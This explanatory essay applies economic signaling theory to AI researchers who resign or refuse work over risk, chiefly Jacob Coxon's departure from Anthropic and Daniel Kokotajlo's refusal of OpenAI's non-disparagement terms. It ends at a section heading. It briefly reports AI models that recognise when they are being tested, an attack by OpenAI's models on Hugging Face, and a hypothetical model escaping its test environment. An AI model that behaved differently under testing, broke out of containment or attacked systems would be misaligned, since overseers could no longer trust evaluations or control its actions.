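# When AI researchers refuse to work: what a costly refusal tells outsiders about risk

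## What can a refusal tell people outside the company?

Some researchers who build advanced AI systems have given up jobs, company shares or projects because they thought the work was too dangerous to continue. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

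Most of those people were in a poor position to judge whether he was right. A few companies hold the best evidence about the most capable AI systems, often in models the public cannot yet use, and the people who have seen it get their salaries and shares from those companies. Coxon had been one of them, and had used a model that voters and legislators could not yet try. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he got early access in late 2023 to OpenAI's first reasoning model, a system that breaks a large problem into pieces and works through them, and marvelled as it worked on a tricky crossword.

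Outsiders have trouble judging what employees say about their own systems, because an employee who calls them safe may be protecting a product, and one who says they could end the world may be advertising how powerful it is. The sums involved are large. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market debut that November as $1.5 trillion. Coxon expected this suspicion. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while voicing fear in private. If so, people who rely on the press get a milder account of the risk than insiders give in private. But outsiders can't hear those private conversations, so they have to take this claim on trust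 too. They can, however, see for themselves that he resigned.

### Senders, receivers and cheap talk

AI researchers can refuse to work because of a risk in several ways. They can resign, turn down a job offer, stay at the company but decline a particular project, or decline an agreement that would stop them from discussing the risk, even if they lose severance pay as a result. These acts count as refusals only if the person gives the risk as the reason, since someone who resigns over pay, for example, tells outsiders nothing about the risk.

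In this example, the driver is the sender and the passenger waiting at the stop is the receiver. With AI, the sender is the researcher who refuses, and the receiver is any outsider who draws a conclusion from the refusal, such as a voter, a legislator, a journalist or a colleague at another laboratory. The sender is worth watching because they have private information, meaning evidence about the risk that the receiver cannot observe, such as how the brake pedal feels underfoot. This is an old problem in economics. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, lists sellers who know more about their cars than buyers do, borrowers who know more than lenders about their own creditworthiness, and insurance clients who know more than the insurer about their accident risk.

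Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the receiver cannot check. When a stranger selling a used car says "She runs beautifully", the buyer learns nothing, because the owner of a wreck can say it as easily as the owner of a sound car. Words alone can be believed when people want the same thing, as when two friends carrying a sofa downstairs tell each other "left a bit". The economist Michael Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, points out that signals are not very complicated when both sides want accurate information to pass between them, but that in markets with hidden differences in quality, the two sides usually don't fully share that wish.

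A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it worth doing only for senders with certain information. A car dealer's guarantee is the textbook case. It costs a dealer much more if he knows the gearbox is about to fail than if he knows the car is sound, so a dealer with a bad car has a reason not to offer it. The driver who gives up his wages over the brakes also sends a costly signal, provided he would have kept driving if he had thought the brakes were fine.

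### Why schooling can reveal ability without teaching anything

That proviso matters most, and the argument for it comes from the job market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker 1, and schooling makes neither more productive. Counting money, time and effort, each unit of schooling costs a less able applicant 1 and an able applicant 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. An able applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 available without studying. A less able applicant who studies ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. So only the able applicants study, and employers find that a diploma predicts ability just as they had assumed, even though schooling made nobody more productive.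 Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives the same result.

A diploma is useful as evidence only if schooling costs some applicants more than others. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. Economists call an outcome separating when people with different information act differently, and pooling when they act alike. Spence shows that pooling can be stable even when schooling is expensive. Everyone gets the schooling because employers expect it, and employers still can't tell applicants apart. Likewise, the size of the sacrifice someone makes by resigning does not settle much by itself. Outsiders also have to ask whether a colleague with more reassuring evidence would have made the same sacrifice.

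Spence counts psychic costs as well as money, so losing friends or standing can make a refusal informative, just as losing pay can. He also remarks that a student "need not think of himself as signaling". Likewise, a researcher who leaves simply because he can no longer bear to do the work may inform outsiders as well as one who leaves to make a point, and possibly better, since he isn't trying to persuade anybody. The analogy is imperfect because refusing generally doesn't bring a researcher higher pay, as education does for Spence's students. The researcher needs another reason to accept the losses, most obviously the wish to have no part in a disaster, and that wish should grow with the danger he sees.

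### How far to change one's mind

An act can carry information and still carry very little of it. Spence described employers as revising their probabilities, from prior to posterior, as each round of hiring showed them how workers had turned out. The rule for revising is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the receiver's odds before the refusal, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the risk is high than if the risk is low.

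Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears of a refusal and judges that such a refusal is four times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. Multiplying her odds by 4 makes them even, so she should now think there is a 50% chance that the risk is high.

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are running a high risk and 80 a low one, and that 40% of the high-risk companies and 10% of the low-risk ones have a researcher who refuses to work. That makes eight companies with a refusal in each group. If an outsider knows only that someone at a company has refused, the chance that the company is high-risk is therefore 50%, compared with 20% without that information.

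The 4 is invented for the sake of the arithmetic, but the example does show some things that hold for any number. Refusals do not have to be common to be informative: rates of 4% and 1% would move the legislator just as far as 40% and 10%. They do have to be more common where the risk is high. A refusal that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave her at 20%. And people who agree completely about what a refusal is worth can go on disagreeing about the danger. With the same ratio of 4, someone who starts at 1% ends up at about 4%, and someone who starts at 60% ends up at about 86%. (Before any of this, "high risk" needs a fixed meaning, such as a better than one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within ten years. Otherwise the legislator ends up 50% confident of nothing in particular.)

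### Withdrawing work and conveying information

Outsiders can learn something about risk from an AI researcher's refusal to work, even if the company quickly replaces the researcher. Suppose a bus driver refuses to drive because he thinks the brakes are unsafe. The depot may find another driver by noon and run the bus as usual, but passengers who saw the first driver walk away still have the same reason to go on foot.

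A researcher's refusal has the same two effects. It withdraws labour, which matters more to the company the harder the person is to replace and the more people leave too. It also gives outsiders evidence of what somebody with inside knowledge chose to do, and that evidence can remain useful even if the company replaces the researcher the next day. Either effect can occur without the other. A strike over pay withdraws a lot of labour but gives outsiders no information about risk. If a researcher quits out of fear but tells everyone that he wants to see more of his family, the company loses as much work as it did with Coxon, but outsiders don't learn about his fear.

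Coxon seems to have understood his own case this way. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted that his leaving would not slow the race by itself and presented it as one more insider's voice. His labour was not scarce; the Hindustan Times profile calls him one of hundreds just like him in Silicon Valley's AI companies. He does think that employees matter in large numbers. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he claimed at a Stanford event in November that the companies give lip service to slowing down to avoid a mass exodus of employees, though he also argued that protest aimed at companies achieves less than organising at the national level.

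NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* recounts that he also expressed doubt that evening about whether leaving had been right, since he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. Because the two effects are separate, this doubt about where his work would do the most good is not a retraction of his view of the danger. Ten days later, outside Anthropic's headquarters, he was still warning of potentially highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, The Standard reports. If he had said that the companies now looked safe to him, outsiders would have had reason to reverse part of their update.

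### Sincere, informed and correct

An outsider who concludes from a researcher's refusal that the danger is real has to accept that the researcher is sincere, has relevant evidence, and has judged it correctly. Doubt about any of these lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1. At a ratio of 2, the legislator who started with a 20% probability that the danger is real would raise it only to 33%.

A sacrifice is most useful to outsiders as evidence of sincerity. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have become his, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value. Some AI enthusiasts still treat his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. He told the Hindustan Times profile's interviewer that he made the decision alone and only then asked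 friends and people in AI safety for advice. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), supported Coxon's account of what people there believe. He posted the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports.

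It is less clear how much relevant evidence he had. He had worked with unreleased models, and he told Mills that systems that know when someone is testing them were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. He also rejects the label of whistleblower, saying that he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other. So his private information seems to have been mostly close knowledge of how the models behave and how frightened his colleagues are. That is useful, but it should change an outsider's view of the risk less than news of a concealed test failure would, and it should barely change the view of someone who had already heard the same fears from Hubinger or others.

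A researcher who refuses to work can be honest, and can have seen real warning signs, and still be wrong about the risk. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Huang had a commercial interest in AI, but people without one also disagree about the risk. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web notes that this was a personal estimate, that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements, and that plenty of serious researchers give far lower figures, some of them effectively zero. Giving up shares does little to settle that kind of dispute. Coxon and Hubinger also seem to have held much the same view of the danger, yet Coxon left the company and Hubinger kept working there, so the decision to leave must have depended on something besides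 how large each man thought the danger was.

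## Why is a warning more credible when it costs something?

Coxon and Hubinger both said in public that AI could kill everyone, but only Coxon gave up shares over it. A model with invented numbers can help show what giving up shares adds to a warning. Of the 100 companies in the earlier example, 20 are high-risk and 80 are low-risk, so an outsider starts with a 20% estimate that any one of them is high-risk.

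Each company employs one researcher with private information about its risk, and her evidence is right 80% of the time. It looks alarming at 16 of the 20 high-risk companies and, by mistake, at 16 of the 80 low-risk ones. Half of the 32 researchers who see alarming evidence therefore work at high-risk companies, so each of them should put the chance that her company is high-risk at 50%. The other 68 see reassuring evidence, but 4 of them work at high-risk companies, so each of the 68 should put the chance at 5.9%.

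If the researchers simply reported what they had seen, the outsider would move to 50% or 5.9% along with them. But suppose each researcher gains from sounding alarmed. Maybe she likes the attention, or wants a law that would slow down a rival. Warning is free, so she warns whichever kind of evidence she has, and all 100 researchers end up warning. The outsider can see this coming and stays at 20%. The 32 who have seen something alarming are telling the truth, and it does them no good at all. (An employee who wants customers to feel safe has the opposite problem. She always says that things are fine, and the outsider stays at 20% again.)

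Outsiders are seldom sure whether a researcher is honest. Suppose half of researchers are honest and the other half would warn whatever the risk. Then 90% of researchers at high-risk companies warn, and so do 60% of those at low-risk ones. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises an outsider's estimate that the company is high-risk from 20% to 27%. Reassurance is much stronger evidence than a warning here, because only honest researchers say that things look fine. An outsider who hears it should lower the estimate from 20% to 5.9%.

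### When words alone are enough

In this example, the researcher benefits from lying because the researcher and the outsider want different things. The two friends with the sofa can believe each other because they want the same outcome. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the opposite extreme, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The listener then learns nothing useful from the speaker, and economists call this kind of talk babbling. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, noted the contrast in 1960.

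Most people who warn about AI share some, but not all, of their audience's interests. A researcher and a voter both want to survive the next ten years, but the researcher may want stricter laws than the voter would choose even if the voter knew everything she knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the better-informed side divides the possible truths into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the truth lies in.

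An example shows why the report has to be vague. Put the risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and let the outsider think every level equally likely to begin with. The researcher knows the true level and wants the outsider to act as if it were 10 points higher. If outsiders believed exact figures, she would add 10 to hers. They would learn to subtract 10, she would add 20, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But she can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 30. An outsider who hears "below 30" guesses 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 30" guesses 65. A researcher who knows that the risk is 20 would like the outsider to believe 30. Claiming "above 30" would push the outsider to 65, which is much further from what she wants than 15 is, so she tells the truth. (The line falls at 30 because a researcher there wants the outsider to believe 40, exactly halfway between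 15 and 65.)

A researcher with a bias of 5 points can credibly report three grades of risk, divided at about 13 and 47, but one with a bias of 25 points or more can't credibly report anything. So an outsider who suspects a researcher of exaggerating slightly should trust the rough grade and ignore the exact figure. By this reasoning, Hubinger's "more than 10%" is easier to believe than "13.5%" would have been.

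A statement can also be informative if the speaker might be penalized later for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable claims, which a speaker can withhold but not falsify, at the other. Some claims about AI are close to the verifiable end. If a researcher says that a model broke out of its test environment on a particular date, investigators can ask for the logs. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody will ask, and that a researcher who made the story up would then lose a career worth $2 million to her. Lying would cost her $1 million on average, while telling the truth would cost her nothing, so an honest researcher is better off than if she had to resign to be believed.

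People who expect to keep giving warnings put their reputations at risk if they are wrong, which also makes their warnings somewhat more credible. This risk adds less credibility to the warnings that matter most here. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are wrong, outsiders will find out only long after they had to decide how to respond, and nobody would survive to confirm the warning if AI did kill everyone.

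Even when events seem to refute a warning, the speaker may not suffer for it. According to *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it, and by the article's account the only effect was that people grew more curious about what the company was building. If that is right, OpenAI benefited from its false alarm.

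### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many critics think that AI companies benefit from general alarm about AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, asks what could be more powerful than a technology that might cause extinction, and what else could justify so much investment. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", Serazio writes. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) extends the charge from executives to researchers, who, on this view, are announcing that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented funding.

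David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in rules that would sideline its competitors, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. In the same report, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, said the companies' talk of slowing down sounded to him like marketing before a stock-market debut. The Straits Times piece cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people trust an argument more when the speaker admits its weak points, so a company that admits the dangers of its product may find it easier to sell.

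All of these critics are describing the researcher who warns whatever her evidence. If they are right, the outsider should ignore the companies' warnings and stay at 20%, not drop to 5%. A warning that would have come either way isn't evidence that the risk is lower, just as an advertisement for smoke alarms isn't evidence that houses don't burn. Serazio accepts this. He says that the risks and rewards can both be real, and that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

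Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, thinks the marketing theory is plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed.

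This is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about what the companies have seen since. Most of the academics in the survey have no access to unreleased models. And if Amodei was already giving this warning in 2013, outsiders learn little about the models of 2026 from hearing him repeat it. He may well have seen frightening things in them, but he would probably be warning people even if he hadn't.

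A warning is much more credible when it goes against the interests of the person who gives it. In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert studied how a rational decision maker should use imperfect and biased advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

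A warning is more credible from an adviser who is biased against giving it, because he needs stronger evidence before he will warn. We can split the alarming evidence from the earlier example into two grades. At high-risk companies, 50% of researchers see mildly alarming evidence and 30% see very alarming evidence. At low-risk companies, the figures are 17% and 3%. A neutral adviser warns in either case, so the ratio is still 80 to 20, or 4, and his warning raises the outsider's estimate that the company is high-risk to 50%. An adviser who is loyal to the company warns only when the evidence is very alarming. His ratio is 30 to 3, or 10, and his warning raises the estimate to 71%. But his silence is less reassuring. It lowers the estimate only to about 15%, while a neutral adviser's silence would lower it to 5.9%.

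*Audi Alteram Partem*, a working paper on how people choose their sources, applies the same idea to two sources with opposite biases. Each tells the truth if it knows it, and otherwise reports what it would like to be true. A listener generally does better to consult the source that shares her own leaning, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. This is reasonable, even if it looks closed-minded. If a legislator thinks the risk is probably low, an industry-friendly source will warn her only if it knows the risk is high, while an alarmist source might warn her either way.

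So it matters a great deal whether alarm is good or bad for an AI company, and people who follow the industry disagree. TechCrunch's editors argued over it in September 2026, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that investors might now value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous, since danger implies capability. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the software site Hugging Face, looked like signs that the companies had not fully mastered their own systems, not like polished publicity. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues on business grounds against the idea that the warnings are marketing, because politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed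 fast growth to justify their valuations.

Anthropic's warnings didn't ruin its $1.5 trillion debut, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Until that is known, outsiders have no good grounds for treating a company's warning as either an admission against interest or an advertisement. A researcher's warning is easier to interpret if she has left without her shares, because she no longer gains or loses when the company's value changes. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, distinguished Coxon from the executives for a related reason: Coxon had sacrificed his career for his judgement.

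### What a price changes

Go back to the 100 researchers and let refusing cost something. Suppose that, if the risk is real, a researcher would give up $10 million to have no part in the work, and that if it isn't real she would give up nothing. She doesn't know which is the case, so refusing is worth $10 million multiplied by her own estimate of the chance. That makes $5 million for a researcher with alarming evidence and about $0.59 million for one with reassuring evidence. She refuses if the price is lower than that. (She isn't trying to persuade anyone. She would make the same choice if no outsider ever heard about it.)

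| Price of refusing | Who refuses | Outsider's estimate after a refusal | Outsider's estimate if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $0.59 million | All 100 researchers | 20% | Nobody stays |
| Between about $0.59 million and $5 million | The 32 with alarming evidence | 50% | 5.9% |
| Above $5 million | Nobody | Nobody refuses | 20% |

If refusing means giving up $3 million in shares, for example, the 32 researchers with alarming evidence refuse and the other 68 stay. An outsider then estimates the risk at 50% after seeing a researcher refuse, or 5.9% after seeing one stay. The outsider would reach the same estimates if all 100 told the truth, but this way doesn't have to trust any of them.

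No price can make the warning more credible than 50% does. At that price, the outsider believes exactly what the researcher believes, and the researcher's own evidence is still wrong one time in five. A researcher who would give up a fortune may be very sincere, but she has no extra evidence.

If refusing costs only $300,000, all 100 researchers refuse, and the outsider learns no more than from free warnings. If it costs $6 million, all 100 stay, and the outsider learns nothing from their silence. It would be a bad mistake to find that silence comforting, since 32 of these researchers have seen alarming evidence and stay because leaving is too expensive.

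A sacrifice of $1 million is therefore just as informative here as one of $4.9 million, since only researchers with alarming evidence would make either. *Costly signaling in autocracy* gives a political example of a large sacrifice that achieves nothing. A ruler wants to deter a revolt by convincing citizens that he would use violence against them. In the paper's model, he can't convey this by giving them wealth, but under some conditions he can by a show of force. Even an enormous gift fails if a ruler who would never shoot is just as willing to make it.

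Spence's students differ in how much schooling costs them. The researchers all lose the same $3 million, but refusing is worth more to those who are more frightened, so outsiders can tell them apart. Economists call this kind of sacrifice burned money because it benefits nobody directly and costs every sender the same amount. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) added it to Crawford and Sobel's model, so that the sender could speak, burn money or do both.

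*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrects a mistake in their main theorem. The corrected theorem still implies that a sender who can burn as much money as she likes can reveal exactly what she knows, by burning more the higher the true value is. The researcher who could only say "above 30" could then communicate the difference between 47 and 52. But a researcher who resigns can't adjust how much she gives up, because her contract fixes it, so outsiders learn only that she was frightened enough to accept that loss.

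Kartik also proved that when a sender can burn only a very small amount of money, the outcome is very close to that of talk alone. Signing an open letter should therefore persuade outsiders only slightly more than talk does, because signers usually give up little. He also showed that if the two sides' interests are too far apart for talk alone to be believable, burning money does not make the accompanying words believable either, apart from rare borderline cases. If two researchers give up the same sum, and one says the danger is a stolen model while the other says it is a model nobody can control, outsiders have reason to take both seriously. But the money doesn't help them decide which story is right, so they need other evidence for the details.

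Some people are credible without giving anything up. *Information, Access and Contributions* (Lohmann 1993) models lobbying by interest groups that bring private information to a policymaker. Groups that want what the policymaker's constituents want get access for free and tell the truth. Groups whose interests conflict with the constituents' have to make a contribution before their reports become credible. By the same reasoning, a researcher whom the public already regards as being on its side could simply speak, while one suspected of wanting attention or a favourable law has to give something up. Each group in the model would also prefer that another group paid, because the information is useful to all of them whoever supplies it. Researchers at the same company may likewise each prefer that a colleague resign.

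The largest difficulty in using the model is the $10 million it assumes a researcher would give up to avoid taking part in a real danger. Nobody knows this figure for a real researcher, quite possibly not even the researcher herself, and both ends of the range of informative prices move with it. If she would give up only $2 million, the range runs from about $0.12 million to $1 million. If she would give up $100 million, it runs from about $5.9 million to $50 million. A sacrifice of $3 million therefore separates the alarmed from the reassured only among people whose figure is between about $6 million and $51 million. People below that range never refuse at this price, and people above it refuse even when their evidence is reassuring. The extreme case is the unconditional objector, who would refuse whatever the evidence showed.

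Suppose the outsider thinks that half of the researchers have a figure of $10 million and half a figure of $100 million. If refusing costs $3 million, the $100 million researchers all refuse, and the others refuse only if their evidence is alarming. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a refusal raises the outsider's estimate only to 27%, the same as when half the researchers warned for free regardless of what they knew. If refusing costs $7 million, the $10 million researchers all stay, and the $100 million researchers refuse only if their evidence is alarming. The ratio rises back to 4, and the estimate to 50%. So a bigger sacrifice can be more informative when it is big enough to deter people who would have refused to work at a lower cost out of habit or principle. But many researchers with alarming evidence then stay silent.

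The range of useful prices also depends on how good the researcher's evidence is. At the original figure of $10 million, if her evidence is right 95% of the time, the range runs from about $0.13 million to $8.3 million, which includes almost any serious sacrifice. If it is right only 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between $1.4 million and $2.7 million. Outsiders therefore learn less from a researcher with poor evidence, both because she knows less and because the sum she has at stake will probably fall outside the range where her choice reveals what she knows.

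### Paying now, later, or only on paper

So far we have assumed that the researcher loses a lump sum for good on the day she refuses. Real refusals also have costs that come later or that she partly recovers, and political scientists who study threats between countries have classified these kinds of cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, as when a government spends money on mobilising troops, from tying hands, as when a leader makes a public threat and will face angry voters if he backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that a government incurs sunk costs at once whatever happens, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it backs down. He added instalment costs, which fall due later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which a government incurs at once but can offset by keeping its word.

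*Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies these four types to AI, using examples from companies and governments. Public commitments to test models tie hands, and spending on test facilities is a sunk cost. Monitoring the use of AI chips costs money every year, while a developer can recover some of what it spends on making models easier to interpret. Companies and governments are mostly trying to show what they intend to do, whereas a researcher who refuses is showing what she believes about the world, so the four types need some changes before they apply to her.

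The simplest case is a sunk cost, which a researcher loses whether or not she turns out to be right. She might give up unvested shares by resigning, or severance pay by refusing to sign an agreement to stay silent. The thresholds of $0.59 million and $5 million apply directly to these losses.

A researcher can tie her hands by vowing in public never to work on such systems again. The vow costs her nothing unless she breaks it. Suppose everyone will know in five years whether the risk was real, she will want her old career back if it wasn't, and breaking the vow would be as bad for her as losing $1 million. A researcher with alarming evidence sees a 50% chance that she will break it, so the vow costs her $0.5 million on average. One with reassuring evidence sees a 94% chance, so it costs her $0.94 million, more than the $0.59 million that refusing is worth to her. The vow alone is therefore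 enough to tell the two apart, even if neither has any shares to lose. Because it costs the reassured researcher more, much as schooling costs Spence's less able students more, it works over a wider range. Any embarrassment as bad as losing between about $0.63 million and $10 million would be enough. The vow works only if people would remember it and hold it against her.

A researcher who moves to a lower-paid job pays for her refusal in instalments. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is a cost in instalments. Other countries may discount the running cost because it lies in the future and the Americans might stop paying it. The researcher might also stop, by returning to the industry. If she earns $500,000 a year less outside it, then even a researcher with reassuring evidence could stay away for about fourteen months before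 the lost pay exceeded what refusing was worth to her. When she leaves, outsiders should therefore count only part of the pay cut, and they can count more of it each year she stays away.

Recoverable costs make a threat between countries more credible, but they can undermine a refusal. Quek compares them to packing your bags during a quarrel. You would have to pack anyway if you left, but the packing is wasted if you stay, so your partner has reason to believe that you will go. In his survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, small costs made a threat more believable only when they were recoverable.

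A researcher who gives up her shares may also recover some of the money. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. If a researcher gives up $3 million and expects to earn back $2.5 million this way, refusing costs her only $0.5 million. That is below the lower threshold, so colleagues with reassuring evidence would refuse too, and outsiders would learn nothing. She can probably earn this money only by continuing to sound alarmed, so outsiders have reason to expect more warnings from her whether or not she has seen more evidence.

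The result would be different if she got the money back only when events proved her right. Suppose she gives up $3 million and gets $2 million back, through a better job or public gratitude, only if the danger turns out to be real. A researcher with alarming evidence expects to recover $1 million and one with reassuring evidence only about $0.12 million, so only the alarmed researcher refuses, and she does so at a lower cost to herself. Outsiders would like refusals to work this way, but in practice publishers and podcast hosts want their authors and guests now, years before anyone can know who was right.

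Companies can recover costs too. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) notes that by April 2026 leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Withholding a product from most of its customers should cost a company a lot in sales, which makes a restriction more credible than a blog post expressing worry. But the Straits Times piece describes Anthropic announcing the Mythos restriction with a slick video while a few approved companies, including Apple and Amazon, got access. If the publicity is worth as much as the lost sales, a company with a harmless model would have the same reason to restrict access to it.

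Outsiders can also misjudge a real cost. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that people sometimes send signals without meaning to. Losing $3 million would seem enormous to a voter on an ordinary salary, but a researcher who has $20 million may hardly notice it, and may be willing to give it up over a danger she considers quite unlikely.

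## What do AI researchers give up when they refuse?

A researcher who refuses gives up the difference between what she expected to have if she stayed and what she expected to have after leaving. Pay and shares are the easiest part to count. She may also lose standing among her colleagues, influence over what the company does, and the chance of similar work later. She has to estimate all of these when she decides. Her actual losses may turn out to be much smaller or larger, but outsiders can judge how worried she was only by what she expected to lose.

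Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have lost much less than he feared. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares, which already belonged to them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and wrote on the forum LessWrong that the shares he had given up probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put their value at about $1.7 million.

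Those two figures imply that the family had roughly $2 million. Economists often assume that losing a given fraction of their wealth hurts rich and poor people about equally. On that assumption, a researcher with $20 million would have to give up $17 million to match Kokotajlo's sacrifice. Giving up $1.7 million, as he did, would hurt her about as much as losing $170,000 would have hurt him.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not take them from people who refused to sign. OpenAI also released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. So Kokotajlo appears to have kept his shares, and his refusal cost him little in the end.

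His refusal is still a costly signal, because he refused before he knew any of this. His expected loss was about $1.5 million if he thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would take the shares, but only $170,000 if he was fairly sure the company was bluffing and put the chance at 10%. Before OpenAI changed its policy, he was writing about the shares as already gone, which suggests that his own estimate was closer to 90%.

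OpenAI's change of policy made later refusals less informative. Someone who leaves the company today and refuses to promise silence risks losing few or no shares, so outsiders should infer much less from that refusal than from Kokotajlo's.

Declining the agreement also told outsiders something that his resignation alone did not. An employee who has nothing bad to say about a company loses little by promising not to say it, while one who has a warning to give loses the chance to give it. The price was the same for both, but keeping the right to speak was worth more to the second. (Someone who objects to silencing agreements on principle would decline too, even with nothing to report.)

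### The shares Coxon left behind

Coxon's case is more complicated because he had shares in two companies and gave up only one set. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees' first shares vested. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

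The timing is good evidence that he was in a hurry. Someone who wanted to leave but also wanted the money would normally have waited until after the autumn. But the shares may have mattered little to him compared with what he already had, and outsiders can't rule that out without knowing how large the grant was.

Nor can they work out his loss from the November price of Anthropic's shares, because he resigned in early September. The following month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*, the stock-market debut looked likely to value the company at roughly $2 trillion, though some investors were considering about $1.5 trillion. The lower figure proved right, and The Standard reports that the company was worth $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day of trading. A holding worth $3 million at a valuation of $2 trillion would be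 worth $2.25 million at $1.5 trillion and $1.95 million at $1.3 trillion.

The colleagues who stayed don't have the money yet either. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* says that many employees will become millionaires as they sell their vested shares, but that many can't sell or give away most of those shares until spring 2027. If the price collapses before then, Coxon will have given up very little, but that would be luck and shouldn't change anyone's view of how frightened he was in September.

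Researchers who fear a disaster should value their shares less. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will be alive to spend money in 2030 should value $3 million payable that year at no more than $2.1 million, while a colleague who expects no disaster values it at close to the full amount. The more frightened researcher therefore loses less by giving up distant payments, much as schooling is easier for able students in Spence's signaling model. Giving up distant payments should therefore distinguish the two researchers somewhat better than giving up the same sum in cash.

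### The shares he kept

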